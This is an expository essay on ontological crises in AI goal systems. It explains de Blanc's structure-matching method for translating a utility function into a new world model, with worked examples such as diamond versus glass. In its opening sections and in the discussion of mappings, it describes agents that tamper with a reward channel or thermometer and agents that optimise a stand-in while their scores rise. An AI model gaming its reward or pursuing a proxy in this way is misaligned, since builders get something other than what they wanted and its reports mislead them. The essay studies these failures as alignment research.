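# When automatic translation of values between ontologies picks the wrong things

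## What happens to a value when the model it was stated in is replaced?

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal has no definition in the ontology it has come to accept. An ontology here is the set of things, states and relations that an agent uses to model the world. A chess program's ontology consists of squares, pieces and moves, while most people, most of the time, think in terms of other people, furniture, food and weather. The problem is sharpest for machines, because a programmer has to write down a machine's goal. A standard way to do this is with a utility function, which gives each state of the agent's model a number for how good it is. A goal's referent is the thing in the world that the goal is about.

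Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that uses classical physics to model the world and whose goal is to hold some region of space at a particular temperature. The goal is easy to state because temperature depends on how atoms move, and the agent's model includes atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, the new model may not refer to atoms at all, since they are not fundamental in quantum physics. The region's temperature has not changed, but the agent's utility function still needs the motion of atoms as input, and the new model does not supply it. Until the agent decides how to handle this, it cannot rank its plans.

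A programmer could try to avoid the problem in two ways, but de Blanc finds both unsatisfactory. The first is to forbid the agent to change its ontology, which de Blanc points out would leave it not very powerful. The second is to state the goal only in terms of what the agent perceives, since the range of possible sensor readings stays the same whatever the agent believes about physics. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, does this by trying to maximise the numbers arriving on a reward channel. But an agent's builders want certain changes in the world, the reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal. For example, an agent whose goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees could tamper with the thermometer instead of heating the room.

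### Counting diamonds

The standard example in this literature is an agent that wants diamonds. It comes from *Ontology identification problem*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Diamond was chosen deliberately because people would argue about what "happiness" or "justice" means, while the amount of diamond in the universe seems to have a precise definition as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

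Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They give the agent a model in which every atom is a token with a number for its element, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function is then a few lines of code that count the tokens numbered 6 whose lists hold exactly four other tokens numbered 6.

Then the agent discovers nuclei. Its best model now contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and nothing in it is labelled 6. The common-sense view is that carbon atoms were always nuclei with six protons and bonds were always shared electrons, so the agent should keep making the same stones. Arbital calls getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem, and lists it as open, with no candidate formula that would produce the common-sense behaviour in general.

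The new model also raises questions that nobody could have asked in the old one. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier, because its nucleus has eight neutrons instead of the usual six. The old utility function doesn't specify whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts in full, because the old ontology didn't distinguish between the two kinds of carbon. A rule that redefines "carbon" in terms of nuclei will answer the question even if nobody meant it to. The article compares this to asking how much to care about chimpanzees, once we know that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them.

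A program that rewrites its internal representation to save memory can lose its token for carbon as completely as one that adopts a new physics. Arbital's article predicts that this kind of rewrite will come much earlier than new physics.

### Putting a mapping in front of the old goal

If the old utility function accepts only old states, one remedy is to convert each new state into an old one first. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The goal is a function U that takes a state of O₀ and returns a number. Now find a mapping φ (the Greek letter phi) that takes a state of O₁ and returns a state of O₀. The translated utility of a new state s is then

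U(φ(s)).

This is de Blanc's approach, and the result is the composition of U with φ. The value moves from the old ontology to the new one, but φ maps new states to old ones, because the agent will be looking at new states and has to work out which old state each one corresponds to.

A small invented example shows how much the resulting utility depends on φ. The old ontology describes the contents of a box in three states: diamond, other stone, and empty. U is 1 for diamond and 0 for the other two. The new ontology describes the same box in terms of nuclei and has four states. In the second, the stone is silicon carbide, a hard, clear crystal that jewellers sell as moissanite and many buyers cannot tell from diamond. Here are three mappings and the utility each produces.

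| New state | Under φ₁ | Under φ₂ | Under φ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| six-proton nuclei, each bound to four of the same | diamond: 1 | other stone: 0 | other stone: 0 |
| silicon carbide | other stone: 0 | diamond: 1 | other stone: 0 |
| graphite | other stone: 0 | other stone: 0 | other stone: 0 |
| nothing in the box | empty: 0 | empty: 0 | empty: 0 |

U is the same in all three columns, but an agent using φ₁ makes diamonds, one using φ₂ makes moissanite, and one using φ₃ has no preference about what is in the box. Each column is a mathematically valid, complete utility function on the new ontology, so an agent can plan with it without ever running into an error. The formula U(φ(s)) defines how to use a mapping but doesn't help in choosing one.

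De Blanc lets φ be uncertain, so for each new state it returns a probability distribution over old states. The natural translated utility is then the average of U under that distribution. With this utility, a little uncertainty in the mapping can lead an agent to consistently produce the wrong thing. Suppose φ maps silicon carbide to "diamond" with probability one half, so that a box of moissanite scores 0.5 and a box of diamond scores 1. Suppose also that moissanite costs a third as much to make, and that the agent adds up its score over many boxes. The agent will make moissanite, because it can fill three boxes for the price of one diamond and score 1.5 instead of 1.

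### Lost, kept or moved

The three columns stand for three things that can happen to a value when its ontology goes.

In the third column, the value has no referent. This may be the right result for some values. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that people mostly care about latent variables, which are variables in a model that a reasoner infers rather than observes. Nobody directly perceives another person's happiness or the inside of a tree. Latent variables may or may not correspond to anything in the world. Someone can want ghosts to actually be happy, not just seem happy, but if there are no ghosts, a helper can do nothing to satisfy that wish. "Tree", by contrast, refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree yields information about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern. Wentworth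 concludes that a solution has to determine whether any given latent variable corresponds to something in the world and, if so, what it corresponds to.

If an agent's only goal refers to something that isn't in the new model, all outcomes score the same. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another, so some accident of its programming will decide what it does, which could still be harmful.

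The first column shows the good outcome, in which the value still applies to what it was originally about. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that this ought to be the default, using heat as an example. Imagine a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy. Some of its members despair because they conclude that there is no real warmth, only moving particles. Others say that hot water is as hot as ever and that they now know what its heat consists of. The article endorses the second response. Its general rule is that when X turns out to be composed of Y, one should by default feel about Y as one felt about X.

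Arbital's argument for the rule is modest. It appeals to the intuitions of people who have not yet picked a theory, few of whom would want to end up valuing nothing. Consistency does not determine what a confused person should value, because a being that has dropped all concern for warmth is consistent, and so is one that values kinetic energy under the name of heat. The rule also assumes that the composition is already known and tidy. If the species had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, physics and chemistry would show that they are two, and the species would have to reconsider whether both inherit the value. The principle therefore gives a reason to translate, but someone still has to supply the φ.

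In the second column, the mapping assigns the value to a stand-in, which is something other than what was valued. This case is harder to detect than the blank one. The φ₂ agent plans as competently as before, builds its furnaces, fills its boxes with clear hard crystals and records a rising score. Nothing has gone wrong according to its own utility function, and a builder who checks on it may see roughly what they hoped to see.

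### An agent that never translates

Arbital's diamond article describes an agent that keeps its old ontology and makes the evidence fit. The agent, AIXI-atomic, is a variant of AIXI, which considers every computer program that could be generating its sensory input and gives more weight to the simpler ones. AIXI-atomic considers only simulated universes made of classical atoms. Each universe contains a computer running the agent, and a fixed rule turns simulated light falling on the agent's webcam into predicted webcam data. This restriction seems to solve the problem, because every hypothesis the agent can entertain contains carbon atoms by construction, so the counting rule can always be applied.

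If this agent sees the results of quantum experiments in the real universe, it can't explain them with a simple universe of classical atoms. It needs a complicated one containing an enormous computer, also built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the output to the agent's webcam. The hypothesis is silly to a human reader, but it is the simplest permitted one that fits, so the agent comes to believe it. The agent then believes that the stones we call diamonds are part of a simulation and contain no carbon atoms in its sense. The diamonds that count are in the universe that houses the computer, so the agent picks its actions for their effect there. The article does not predict what such an agent would actually do.

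Letting the agent believe in quarks would not help if its utility function stayed as it was. Suppose it gives probability p to universes with basic carbon atoms and 1 − p to universes made of quarks, and that its utility function, finding no carbon tokens in the latter, returns the same constant c for all of them. The expected utility of an action a is then

p · A(a) + (1 − p) · c,

where A(a) is the amount of diamond the agent expects from a if basic carbon exists. The second term is the same for every action and drops out of any comparison. Even at p = 0.000001 the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that quarks did not exist. It may hold a correct theory of physics and still act only for the sake of the sliver of possibility in which the theory is false.

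The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected, in comments on the article, that the difficulty comes from the choice of example. He argued that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the agent's model, which everyone already agrees is a dead end. An agent that had learned from experience what a word such as "programmer" refers to could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about the referent would probably adjust along with the rest. The objection works against hard-coded definitions, and it makes AIXI-atomic look like a warning about a design that few would choose. It is weaker against the general problem, because a learning process that re-attaches words to things after a change of model is itself a rule for choosing φ, and it can choose well or badly. Christiano also agreed that getting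 agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but he thought this was a strange way to attack it.

### How people manage

People have kept caring about their children through several changes in accepted physics, so one might hope to copy how they do it. *Ontological crisis*, a short encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the clear human example of a believer who loses faith in God and then has to rebuild a set of preferences to suit the new view of life.

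Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI alignment, doubts that this is much of a crisis in the relevant sense. A world of gods, people and dumb matter differs from a world of people and dumb matter by one deletion. A model made of microscopic particles has none of the old entries, and Dai's observation is that hardly anyone has moved their values into such a model. People keep the everyday ontology, with its self, its other people and its objects, leave their values attached to that, and add patches: in a few special circumstances they call on a formula from physics to correct a prediction. Dai thinks this rather clever, since it spares everyone from deciding which movements of particles constitute pain, or which constitute oneself. (Dai's contrasting case is a robot that collects loose change around the house until a prankster upgrades its world model to particle physics, whereupon its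 utility function, no longer receiving any coins as input, crashes.)

So the human record is weaker evidence than it first appears. It shows that people can hold a value for a long time while accepting a physics that doesn't include the things they value, provided nobody tries to reconcile the two. Dai expects the patches to fail in a future where minds run on strange substrates, exist in vast numbers of copies or merge into groups without clear boundaries, because the everyday ontology doesn't determine what counts as a person there. Dai also allows that there may be no principled translation.

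An artificial agent that replaces its model needs a φ, and if its designers cannot write one by hand for every model it might adopt, an automatic rule has to find it. De Blanc proposes searching for the φ that makes the two models look as alike as possible. A mapping is faithful if it keeps a value about the same thing as before, so far as there is a fact about what that was. It is convenient if the agent adopts it because it is easy to find, scores well or makes the value easy to satisfy, without evidence that it keeps the referent. The plain English row labels in the table above make it easy to see which of φ₁ and φ₂ is faithful and which is convenient. An agent in the middle of an ontological crisis has two models but no such labels, so it needs some other way to tell the two kinds of mapping apart.

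## How does a search for matching structure work, and when does it go wrong?

An agent without labels can compare how its two models behave. If a state in the new model responds to the agent's actions and shows up on its sensors just as "diamond" did in the old model, that state is the obvious candidate for diamond. De Blanc turns this idea into an algorithm that gives a sensible answer on one small example. On another equally small example, the same algorithm can attach diamond's value to glass and still score a perfect match.

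### Two models as tables of probabilities

The algorithm works on finite state models, which have a finite number of hidden states that the agent infers but never sees. At each time step, the agent acts, the hidden state changes depending on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Both the change and the reading can be random.

A few matrices fully describe a model with n states. Each action x has an n × n transition matrix Tˣ (the x is a label, not a power). Each column of Tˣ corresponds to the state the agent leaves and gives the probability of arriving in each state, with one row per arrival state. A single sensor matrix A also has one column per state, which lists the probability of each reading in that state. T₀ˣ and A₀ belong to the old model, and T₁ˣ and A₁ belong to the new one.

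De Blanc treats the possible actions and sensor readings as fixed features of the agent's body, so they stay the same when the model changes. The two models can differ on everything behind the sensors, but both describe how the same actions affect the same readings. The search can use only this shared information to match them.

De Blanc expects a practical agent to spread its belief over many ontologies. Programmers would write one ontology by hand and define a utility function over it, and the algorithm would translate that function into all the others before the agent started running. The paper works through the simpler case of one old ontology and one new one.

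### What the search minimises

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ, the mapping from new states to old ones:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so the labels on the states make no difference.
- If the models are isomorphic, meaning that some one-to-one mapping preserves every transition and sensor probability, φ should be an isomorphism.
- If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

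The middle requirement seems unnecessary, since an agent has no reason to replace a model with a copy of it. De Blanc includes it mainly as a special case of the last requirement, which he justifies by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble reality and therefore the other.

Isomorphisms are invertible, so the algorithm looks for a pair of maps, φ and ψ (psi). The second gives each old state a probability distribution over new ones. De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹ but acknowledges that it may not be a true inverse.

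The search looks for translations that let each model simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. φ translates a state of the new model into the old model, the old model predicts the result of action x, and ψ translates that result back. The combined matrix, ψT₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ. In the other direction, φT₁ˣψ should be close to T₀ˣ. The models' sensor predictions should also match, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ close to A₀.

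Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the closeness. For a true distribution p and an approximation q it is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

which is zero when the two are equal and infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For a pair of matrices, D is the sum over their columns. The search then looks for the φ and ψ with the lowest total cost:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ‖ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ‖φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ).

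(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which makes the matrix dimensions clash. The version above follows the paper's verbal description.)

De Blanc minimises the total by hill-climbing. The program starts from random maps, makes small changes, keeps those that lower the total, and stops when no small change helps. It may stop at a local optimum, which is better than any nearby maps but not the best overall, so one runs it several times and keeps the best result.

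### A corridor that turns out to be longer

The paper's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc says in advance what a good answer would be. The agent should stand at the right end or, at a stretch, one step short of it, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought. Different runs of the program ended at several different local optima. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

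| Old cell | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends map to the ends, and the new middle cell is about equally likely to be either of the old inner cells. The translated goal correctly gives 1 to the right end and 0 to every other cell.

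The blending comes from the choice of divergence. If ψ sent each of the four old cells to exactly one new cell, at least one new cell would never appear in the translated predictions. But the agent can enter that cell in the new model, so the divergence would be infinite. The algorithm therefore has to spread probability across new cells, which loses some information. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. That holds for the end cells, and for the old inner cells, which return to themselves with probability about 0.85. But the new middle cell returns to itself with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as one of its neighbours.

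The corridor is also an easy case because the goal cell has a unique sensor reading. Even without that reading, an agent could identify it as the cell where moving right changes nothing. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the translated utility would have been 1 for the new fourth cell and 0.496 for the middle one, which may not be what anyone wanted.

### Diamond or glass

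In an invented case where the sensors are less helpful, a box holds either diamond or glass. The agent can "leave" the contents alone or "swap" them for the other material, and its camera reads "sparkle" for both. The agent values diamond at 1 and glass at 0. It then adopts a model written in terms of nuclei. This model also has two states, a lattice of carbon nuclei and a disordered mass of silicon and oxygen. The correct φ maps the lattice to diamond and the disordered mass to glass.

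The swapped map does the opposite, and it passes every check. It translates the carbon lattice as "glass". The old model predicts that "leave" will keep it glass, which ψ translates back as the carbon lattice, and that "swap" will turn it into diamond, which ψ translates back as the disordered mass. The new model makes the same predictions, and the camera reads "sparkle" throughout. The swapped map therefore has a mismatch of exactly 0, the same as the correct map.

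Between the two lies a ridge. Suppose that φ and ψ each translate both states correctly with probability p. Two actions, two states and two directions of translation contribute eight equal terms, and the total cost is

−8 ln(p² + (1 − p)²).

This is 0 at p = 1 and at p = 0, and it peaks at p = ½ with about 5.5 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). A search that starts with p above ½ descends to the correct map, and one that starts below ½ descends to the swapped map. A random start is equally likely to lead to either map. Repeating the search ten times and keeping the best result doesn't help, because the two maps tie at 0. A random number at the start of the program therefore determines whether the agent's goal is diamond or glass.

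A better instrument breaks the tie. Give the agent a scratch test that reads "hard" 90% of the time for diamond and 10% of the time for glass, and let both models include this fact. The correct map still costs 0. Under the swapped map, the old model predicts "hard" with probability 0.1 where the new model has 0.9, and the reverse for the other state. Each such mismatch costs

0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 0.8 ln 9.

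The term 0.8 ln 9 occurs for two states in two directions, so the swapped map's total is 4 × 0.8 ln 9, or about 7.0 nats. Even a test that was right only 60% of the time would leave some gap, because the swapped map's total would be about 0.3 nats.

Hill-climbing can still get stuck. Near the swapped map, mixing in about a tenth of the correct map lowers the objective to 6.5, and mixing in a little more raises it again. Repeating the search now helps, though, because a run that reaches 0 is better than one stuck at 6.5.

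The scratch test works only because the two models agree about it. If someone had wired the tester's display backwards, the agent might change its model partly because it had found this out. Diamond would usually read "hard" in the old model, while the carbon lattice would usually read "soft" in the new, accurate one. This would reverse the earlier result, giving the correct map a mismatch of 7.0 and the swapped map a mismatch of 0, so the search would pick the swapped map. The agent had presumably been collecting glass because of the faulty display, and it would carry on doing so even though its new model was accurate. De Blanc's argument that two models of one reality should resemble each other is weakest when the old model was wrong about the thing the agent values, which is also when the agent most needs a good translation.

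### Why symmetry produces ties

The tie in the box follows from a general rule about automorphisms, the mappings of a structure onto itself that preserve everything in it. Let α (alpha) be an automorphism of the old model, such as the exchange of diamond and glass before the scratch test. If we apply α to the output of any φ and adjust ψ to undo α, the old model's predictions don't change, so the new pair of maps fits exactly as well as the original. Every automorphism of the old model therefore turns a best mapping into another equally good one, unless it leaves that mapping unchanged. With ten such boxes, each with its own "swap" action, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 maps would fit perfectly, and only one would be right about all ten.

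Ties can cause harm only when the utility function distinguishes states that the rest of the model treats alike. An agent that wanted something sparkling in the box would lose nothing under the swapped map, because its utility function would have the same symmetry as the model. The corridor example could not have shown this problem, because with the two actions fixed, its only automorphism leaves every cell where it is.

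If an automorphism swaps two states, the model predicts the same readings for both after any series of actions, so the agent can't tell them apart. Which one the agent values still matters to the people who wanted diamonds, since they may have a scratch test that can. It may also matter to the agent later, if it gets better instruments after the search has fixed its goal.

A new model may drop the distinction between diamond and glass. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) asks how far a designer can simplify a simulated world for testing an AI before the AI could detect the difference. One of its methods merges states that give the same chance of every reading under every action and the same chance of moving into each merged group. This leaves the interface between agent and world, meaning the statistical relation between actions and outcomes, unchanged, which is an advantage in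 a test environment that has to run on little compute. Applied to the box before the scratch test, the method merges diamond and glass into one state. The map that minimizes de Blanc's criterion then sends that state half to diamond and half to glass, with a value of 4 ln 2, about 2.8 nats. Every box is worth 0.5 whatever is in it, so the agent has no preference left. Unlike with the swapped map, the criterion's value is above zero, so a suspicious programmer would have something to notice.

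### Near-symmetries and other errors

Exact symmetry is probably rare in a detailed model of the world. Diamond and glass, for example, differ in so many ways that some instrument will distinguish them. But near-symmetry is common, and it also causes problems for newer matching methods.

One family of methods, Gromov-Wasserstein matching, pairs up the points of two shapes that share no coordinates. For every two points in one shape, it compares their distance with the distance between their partners in the other, squares the difference, and adds up the squares. It looks for the pairing with the smallest total, which is zero exactly when the two shapes have the same distances between their points. Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, present a solver that handles hundreds of thousands of points in minutes, far more than de Blanc's program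 could handle. They also use it to explore the landscape of possible solutions, and report that its local minima "encode the symmetries of the matching problem". In matching two body scans, for example, a pairing that confuses left and right gets nearly all the distances right, and a local search that has settled on it finds no small change that improves it.

*Globally solving the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for point clouds* (2023) also warns that local methods may settle on the wrong reflection or rotation when objects are symmetric or have repeated patterns. It proposes a solver that looks for the global optimum. This works for near-symmetries because the wrong reflection fits slightly worse than the right one, and a global search will find the difference. When the symmetry is exact, both fit equally well, so no solver can determine which is right from the fit alone.

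Experiments on neurosymbolic systems show similar errors in trained networks. In these systems, a neural network extracts concepts from an input, fixed rules turn the concepts into an answer, and training usually checks only the answer. A driving system can learn to confuse pedestrians with red lights and still stop every time it should. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut, defined as an unintended remapping of concepts that is still optimal for the training objective. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) adds that networks that predict each concept independently, as is common, commit to one of the possible readings with no evidence in its favour. The search in the box does the same when it picks one of two maps that score equally.

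Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, measured how many of these errors come from symmetry. In one experiment, networks learned to recognise handwritten digits from training labels that gave only the result of an arithmetic operation on the digits. All 94 shortcuts that Xu observed, meaning misreadings that still gave the right answer, occurred in multiplication by 0, where the other factor doesn't affect the result. Reading 0 × 3 as 0 × 7 swaps two digits that are interchangeable in that context, which is an automorphism. Reading 0 × 3 as 0 × 0 also keeps the answer, but no automorphism connects the two. Automorphisms accounted for about 70% of the shortcuts. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as zero had, all the shortcuts occurred in multiplication by 7 instead.

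The share of such errors that automorphisms explain depends on the rule. In a second experiment, with synthetic inputs and a rule about the colour, shape, material and size of two objects, networks made 20,223 errors that still gave the right answer, and automorphisms accounted for all of them. Checking a model for symmetries therefore addresses a large source of wrong matches, but possibly not all of them. A structure can also fail to determine what a concept matches because, in some situations, nothing else in the model depends on that concept.

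### What the labels were for

De Blanc had a good reason to make labels irrelevant. Coming third in both models' lists doesn't show that two states are related. Xu found a real case where the order of a list affected the analysis. An earlier definition of symmetry assumed that all the attributes of an object take their values from one shared set. When Xu padded the lists of colours, shapes, materials and sizes to the same length to satisfy this assumption, symmetry failed to explain 90.91% of solution pairs. When each attribute kept its own values, the figure was 0%. In the padded version, the order of the attributes in a configuration file determined which values counted as interchangeable.

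But a label can be more than a position in a list. In the box, the word "diamond" on one of the old states records what the programmers were talking about. Before the scratch test nothing else in the old model distinguishes that state from "glass", apart from the utility that the programmers attached to it. A rule that looks only at structure throws this record away together with the list positions. (Philosophers have proved far more general results about how little structure settles about reference, but two states are enough to see the difficulty.)

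An arbitrary rule for breaking ties doesn't supply the missing information. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues study agents that train separately and then have to cooperate without common names for their options. In their opening example, two agents each pull one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Without labels, the agents can't single out one of the nine, so their best reliable choice is the tenth. In games with several rounds, even strategies that account for all the symmetries can tie. Treutlein and colleagues prove that agents who share a tie-breaking rule do as well as possible without labels, and they build such a rule from a neural network with random weights. They still consider this unsatisfactory because the goal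 was to avoid arbitrary conventions.

A tie-breaking rule would be worse than unsatisfactory for the diamond agent. In the lever game, any choice works as long as both players make it, but the diamond agent needs the correct map. The rule would make every copy of the agent choose the same map, and if that were the swapped one, they would all make glass.

A known pair does help. If someone who can recognise diamond puts one in the box and tells the agent that this state is the old "diamond", the agent can rule out the swapped map. Researchers on graph matching, which looks for corresponding points in two networks, call such pairs seeds. For one matching method and one class of graphs, *Graph matching* (2014) proves that settling l non-trivial symmetries takes at least l seeds. The box has one such symmetry, and one seed settles it. More searching could not have produced the seed, because it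 is information from outside the two models.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), a designer writes a specification of the valued objects, and the agent searches its learned model for structures that fit. If nothing fits, the agent fails or keeps searching. De Blanc's search, by contrast, always returns a best pair of maps, even if the new model contains nothing like what the agent valued, and de Blanc sets no threshold for rejecting a poor match.

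### Early objections and the limits of the method

In the LessWrong discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why the method uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetrical (D(p‖q) and D(q‖p) generally differ), and wondered whether an agent using it would behave erratically as it changed ontologies. Part of this worry is answered by the fact that the total being minimized includes both directions of translation, so it doesn't depend on which model counts as the old one. The paper doesn't justify the choice of measure, though it has consequences, such as the infinite penalty that forces the corridor maps to blend. Another measure could give different maps where the models differ, but it would not have separated diamond from glass, because the two maps give identical predictions and any measure would score them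 equally.

The other complaint was broader. A commenter wrote that choosing an ontology and moving to a new one involve so many hard philosophical problems that the search for specific algorithms "seems doomed or at least highly premature". The commenter also wondered whether de Blanc meant the algorithm seriously or only as a teaching device. The box supports part of the broader complaint, because the failure comes from what the algorithm searches for, and better engineering would not remove it. But the failure was easy to see only because the algorithm was explicit. A vague instruction to "keep valuing the same thing" has no cost function, so nobody could have shown that two incompatible readings of it tie at zero.

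De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, limited to one class of ontologies and computationally intractable for large ones, and describes the paper's purpose as opening the subject. The paper leaves open how to treat continuous models, models whose time steps have different lengths, and large ontologies with internal structure. De Blanc also questions the framing, because uncertainty about which model is right might be the same thing as uncertainty about which state the world is in. In that case, one could give the agent a single large model with utilities for only some of its states and let it generalise to the rest. De Blanc also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values.

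Another open question on the list is what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, which Wentworth regards as the central difficulty. Wentworth argues that if two models share input and output channels, translation reduces to looking for a functional isomorphism between their latent variables, that is, for variables that do the same job in both. Wentworth calls this the easy version, but the box shows that even this version can have more than one solution. In later work on natural latents, Wentworth looks for conditions that guarantee a concept will carry over.

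In the harder version, the models have different input data. One neural network may have learned from ordinary photographs and another from infrared ones, and one agent may observe directly what another has to infer. Before anyone can compare the two models' predictions, they have to find where one model's inputs appear in the other, or place both in a third model of the world that they share. De Blanc's formula can't handle this case, because the term D(A₁‖A₀φ) compares the probabilities of the same readings in two models, and an agent that has exchanged its camera for an infrared sensor no longer has the same readings to compare.

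## Why can the nearest match be the wrong thing?

The swapped map in the box could do harm because it tied with the correct one. A search can also fail when one candidate clearly scores highest, because the closest match to an old concept may not be what the concept was about. A nearest-match mapping sends each concept to the one that scores as most similar in the other ontology. The philosophical case for doing this is good, and much older than the literature on AI.

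### Lewis's case for the nearest match

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, the philosopher David Lewis (1972) uses a murder story to explain how a scientific term gets its meaning when a theory introduces it without a definition. A detective says, among other things, that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, and that X later gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard the names X, Y and Z before, but they understand them because the names stand for whichever three people did all this. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other trio, then it follows from the story and the facts that X is Plum, without anyone having to decide it.

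In general, write the theory as one long sentence T[t], where t is the new term, and put a variable in its place to get T[x]. Anything that makes T[x] true realises the theory. The term then has the definition

t = the one x such that T[x].

For an agent in an ontological crisis, T is the old model and t is "diamond". The agent looks in its new model for the thing that does what diamond did in the old one.

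But theories contain mistakes. Suppose Y really went to the attic at 11:37. Then the detective's story is strictly true of nobody, so X, Y and Z name no one, although everyone in the room can see who is meant. Lewis therefore relaxes the rule so that a term names the nearest realisation of its theory, provided that this realisation is near enough and no other is equally near. The relaxed rule covers most of science because, in Lewis's view, theories are often nearly realised but rarely realised exactly. Under the strict rule, almost any correction to an agent's physics would leave its goal referring to nothing.

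Lewis still held this idea decades later in *Naming the Colours*, which says that "entropy" names the quantity that does what thermodynamics attributes to entropy, "or near enough". Lewis adds that something that fills a role imperfectly may still deserve the name, but only within limits. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis 1970) gives phlogiston, the substance eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off, as a case beyond those limits. The word names nothing, because nothing comes anywhere near doing what phlogiston was supposed to do.

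The search that de Blanc proposed finds the nearest match but omits both of Lewis's provisos, that the match be near enough and that it have no close rival. A programmer could restore them by rejecting any match whose mismatch score is too high or whose closest rival scores almost as low. That would be worth doing, but it is hard to define how to score a mismatch. Lewis calls near-realisation "hard to analyze, but easy to understand", and a program can't measure it without that analysis.

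### When the old theory was wrong about its subject

Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel: he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined that this is false. Dayley's *By Gödel I Do Not Mean Schmidt* retells the story, in which someone named Schmidt discussed the proof only with Gödel and then vanished, and Gödel published Schmidt's manuscript. In that case, the description "author of the incompleteness proof" fits Schmidt and doesn't fit Gödel. Kripke concludes that people who say "Gödel" still mean Gödel rather than Schmidt, and have a false belief about Gödel.

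Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, discusses work by Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich, who argue that speakers in Hong Kong do not share this verdict and take the name to refer to Schmidt. Stanley also notes that the example is only one of Kripke's many arguments against the description theory.

The disagreement may matter less for values than for names, because we can ask what a value was for. Suppose Schmidt, not Gödel, proved incompleteness. A friend's birthday card to Gödel should still go to Gödel, but a prize for the proof should go to Schmidt's heirs, even if the founders wrote "Gödel" in the deed. A rule that picks whoever best fits the description would award the prize correctly but send the card to the wrong person.

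The same thing happens to diamond in a small invented example. In the old model, diamond and graphite both last forever. The new model corrects this and adds a look-alike.

| Model | State | Hardness test | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | diamond | hard | still diamond |
| Old | graphite | soft | still graphite |
| New | real diamond | hard | graphite with probability 0.1 |
| New | look-alike | hard | still the look-alike |
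| New | graphite | soft | still graphite |

(Real diamonds do tend to turn into graphite at ordinary pressure, but far too slowly for anyone to notice.)

The agent values diamond at 1 and graphite at 0, and its only action is to wait. Let a be the probability with which φ sends real diamond to the old "diamond", and r the probability with which ψ sends "diamond" to real diamond rather than to the look-alike. At the minimum of de Blanc's criterion, all the other entries are 0 or 1. The total cost, apart from a constant, is then

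−1.9 ln a − 0.1 ln(1 − a) − 0.9 ln r − ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − r + 0.9ar).

This is lowest at about a = 0.959 and r = 0.455. The look-alike therefore gets a utility of 1, real diamond gets 0.959 and graphite gets 0. In the other direction, the old "diamond" is more likely to become the look-alike than to become diamond.

Real diamond loses value because nothing in the old model ever turns into graphite. The old model can reproduce the 10% chance of finding graphite at the next step only if φ treats the stone as partly graphite already. Matching that chance alone would set a at 0.9, but the stone always reads "hard", which raises a above 0.9. φ doesn't have to treat the look-alike as partly graphite, because it behaves exactly as diamond does in the old model. The agent values real diamond less the more wrong the old model was about it. If real diamond decayed half the time, for example, its utility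 would fall further, to about 0.76.

The mapping goes wrong by giving the look-alike a score of 1, when a faithful mapping would give it 0. A diamond lasts ten steps on average, so an agent that adds up its utility over time expects about 9.6 from each one, while the look-alike yields 1 at every step forever. Rounding away the 0.04 gap between their scores would raise the diamond's expected total only to 10, so the agent would still prefer the look-alike.

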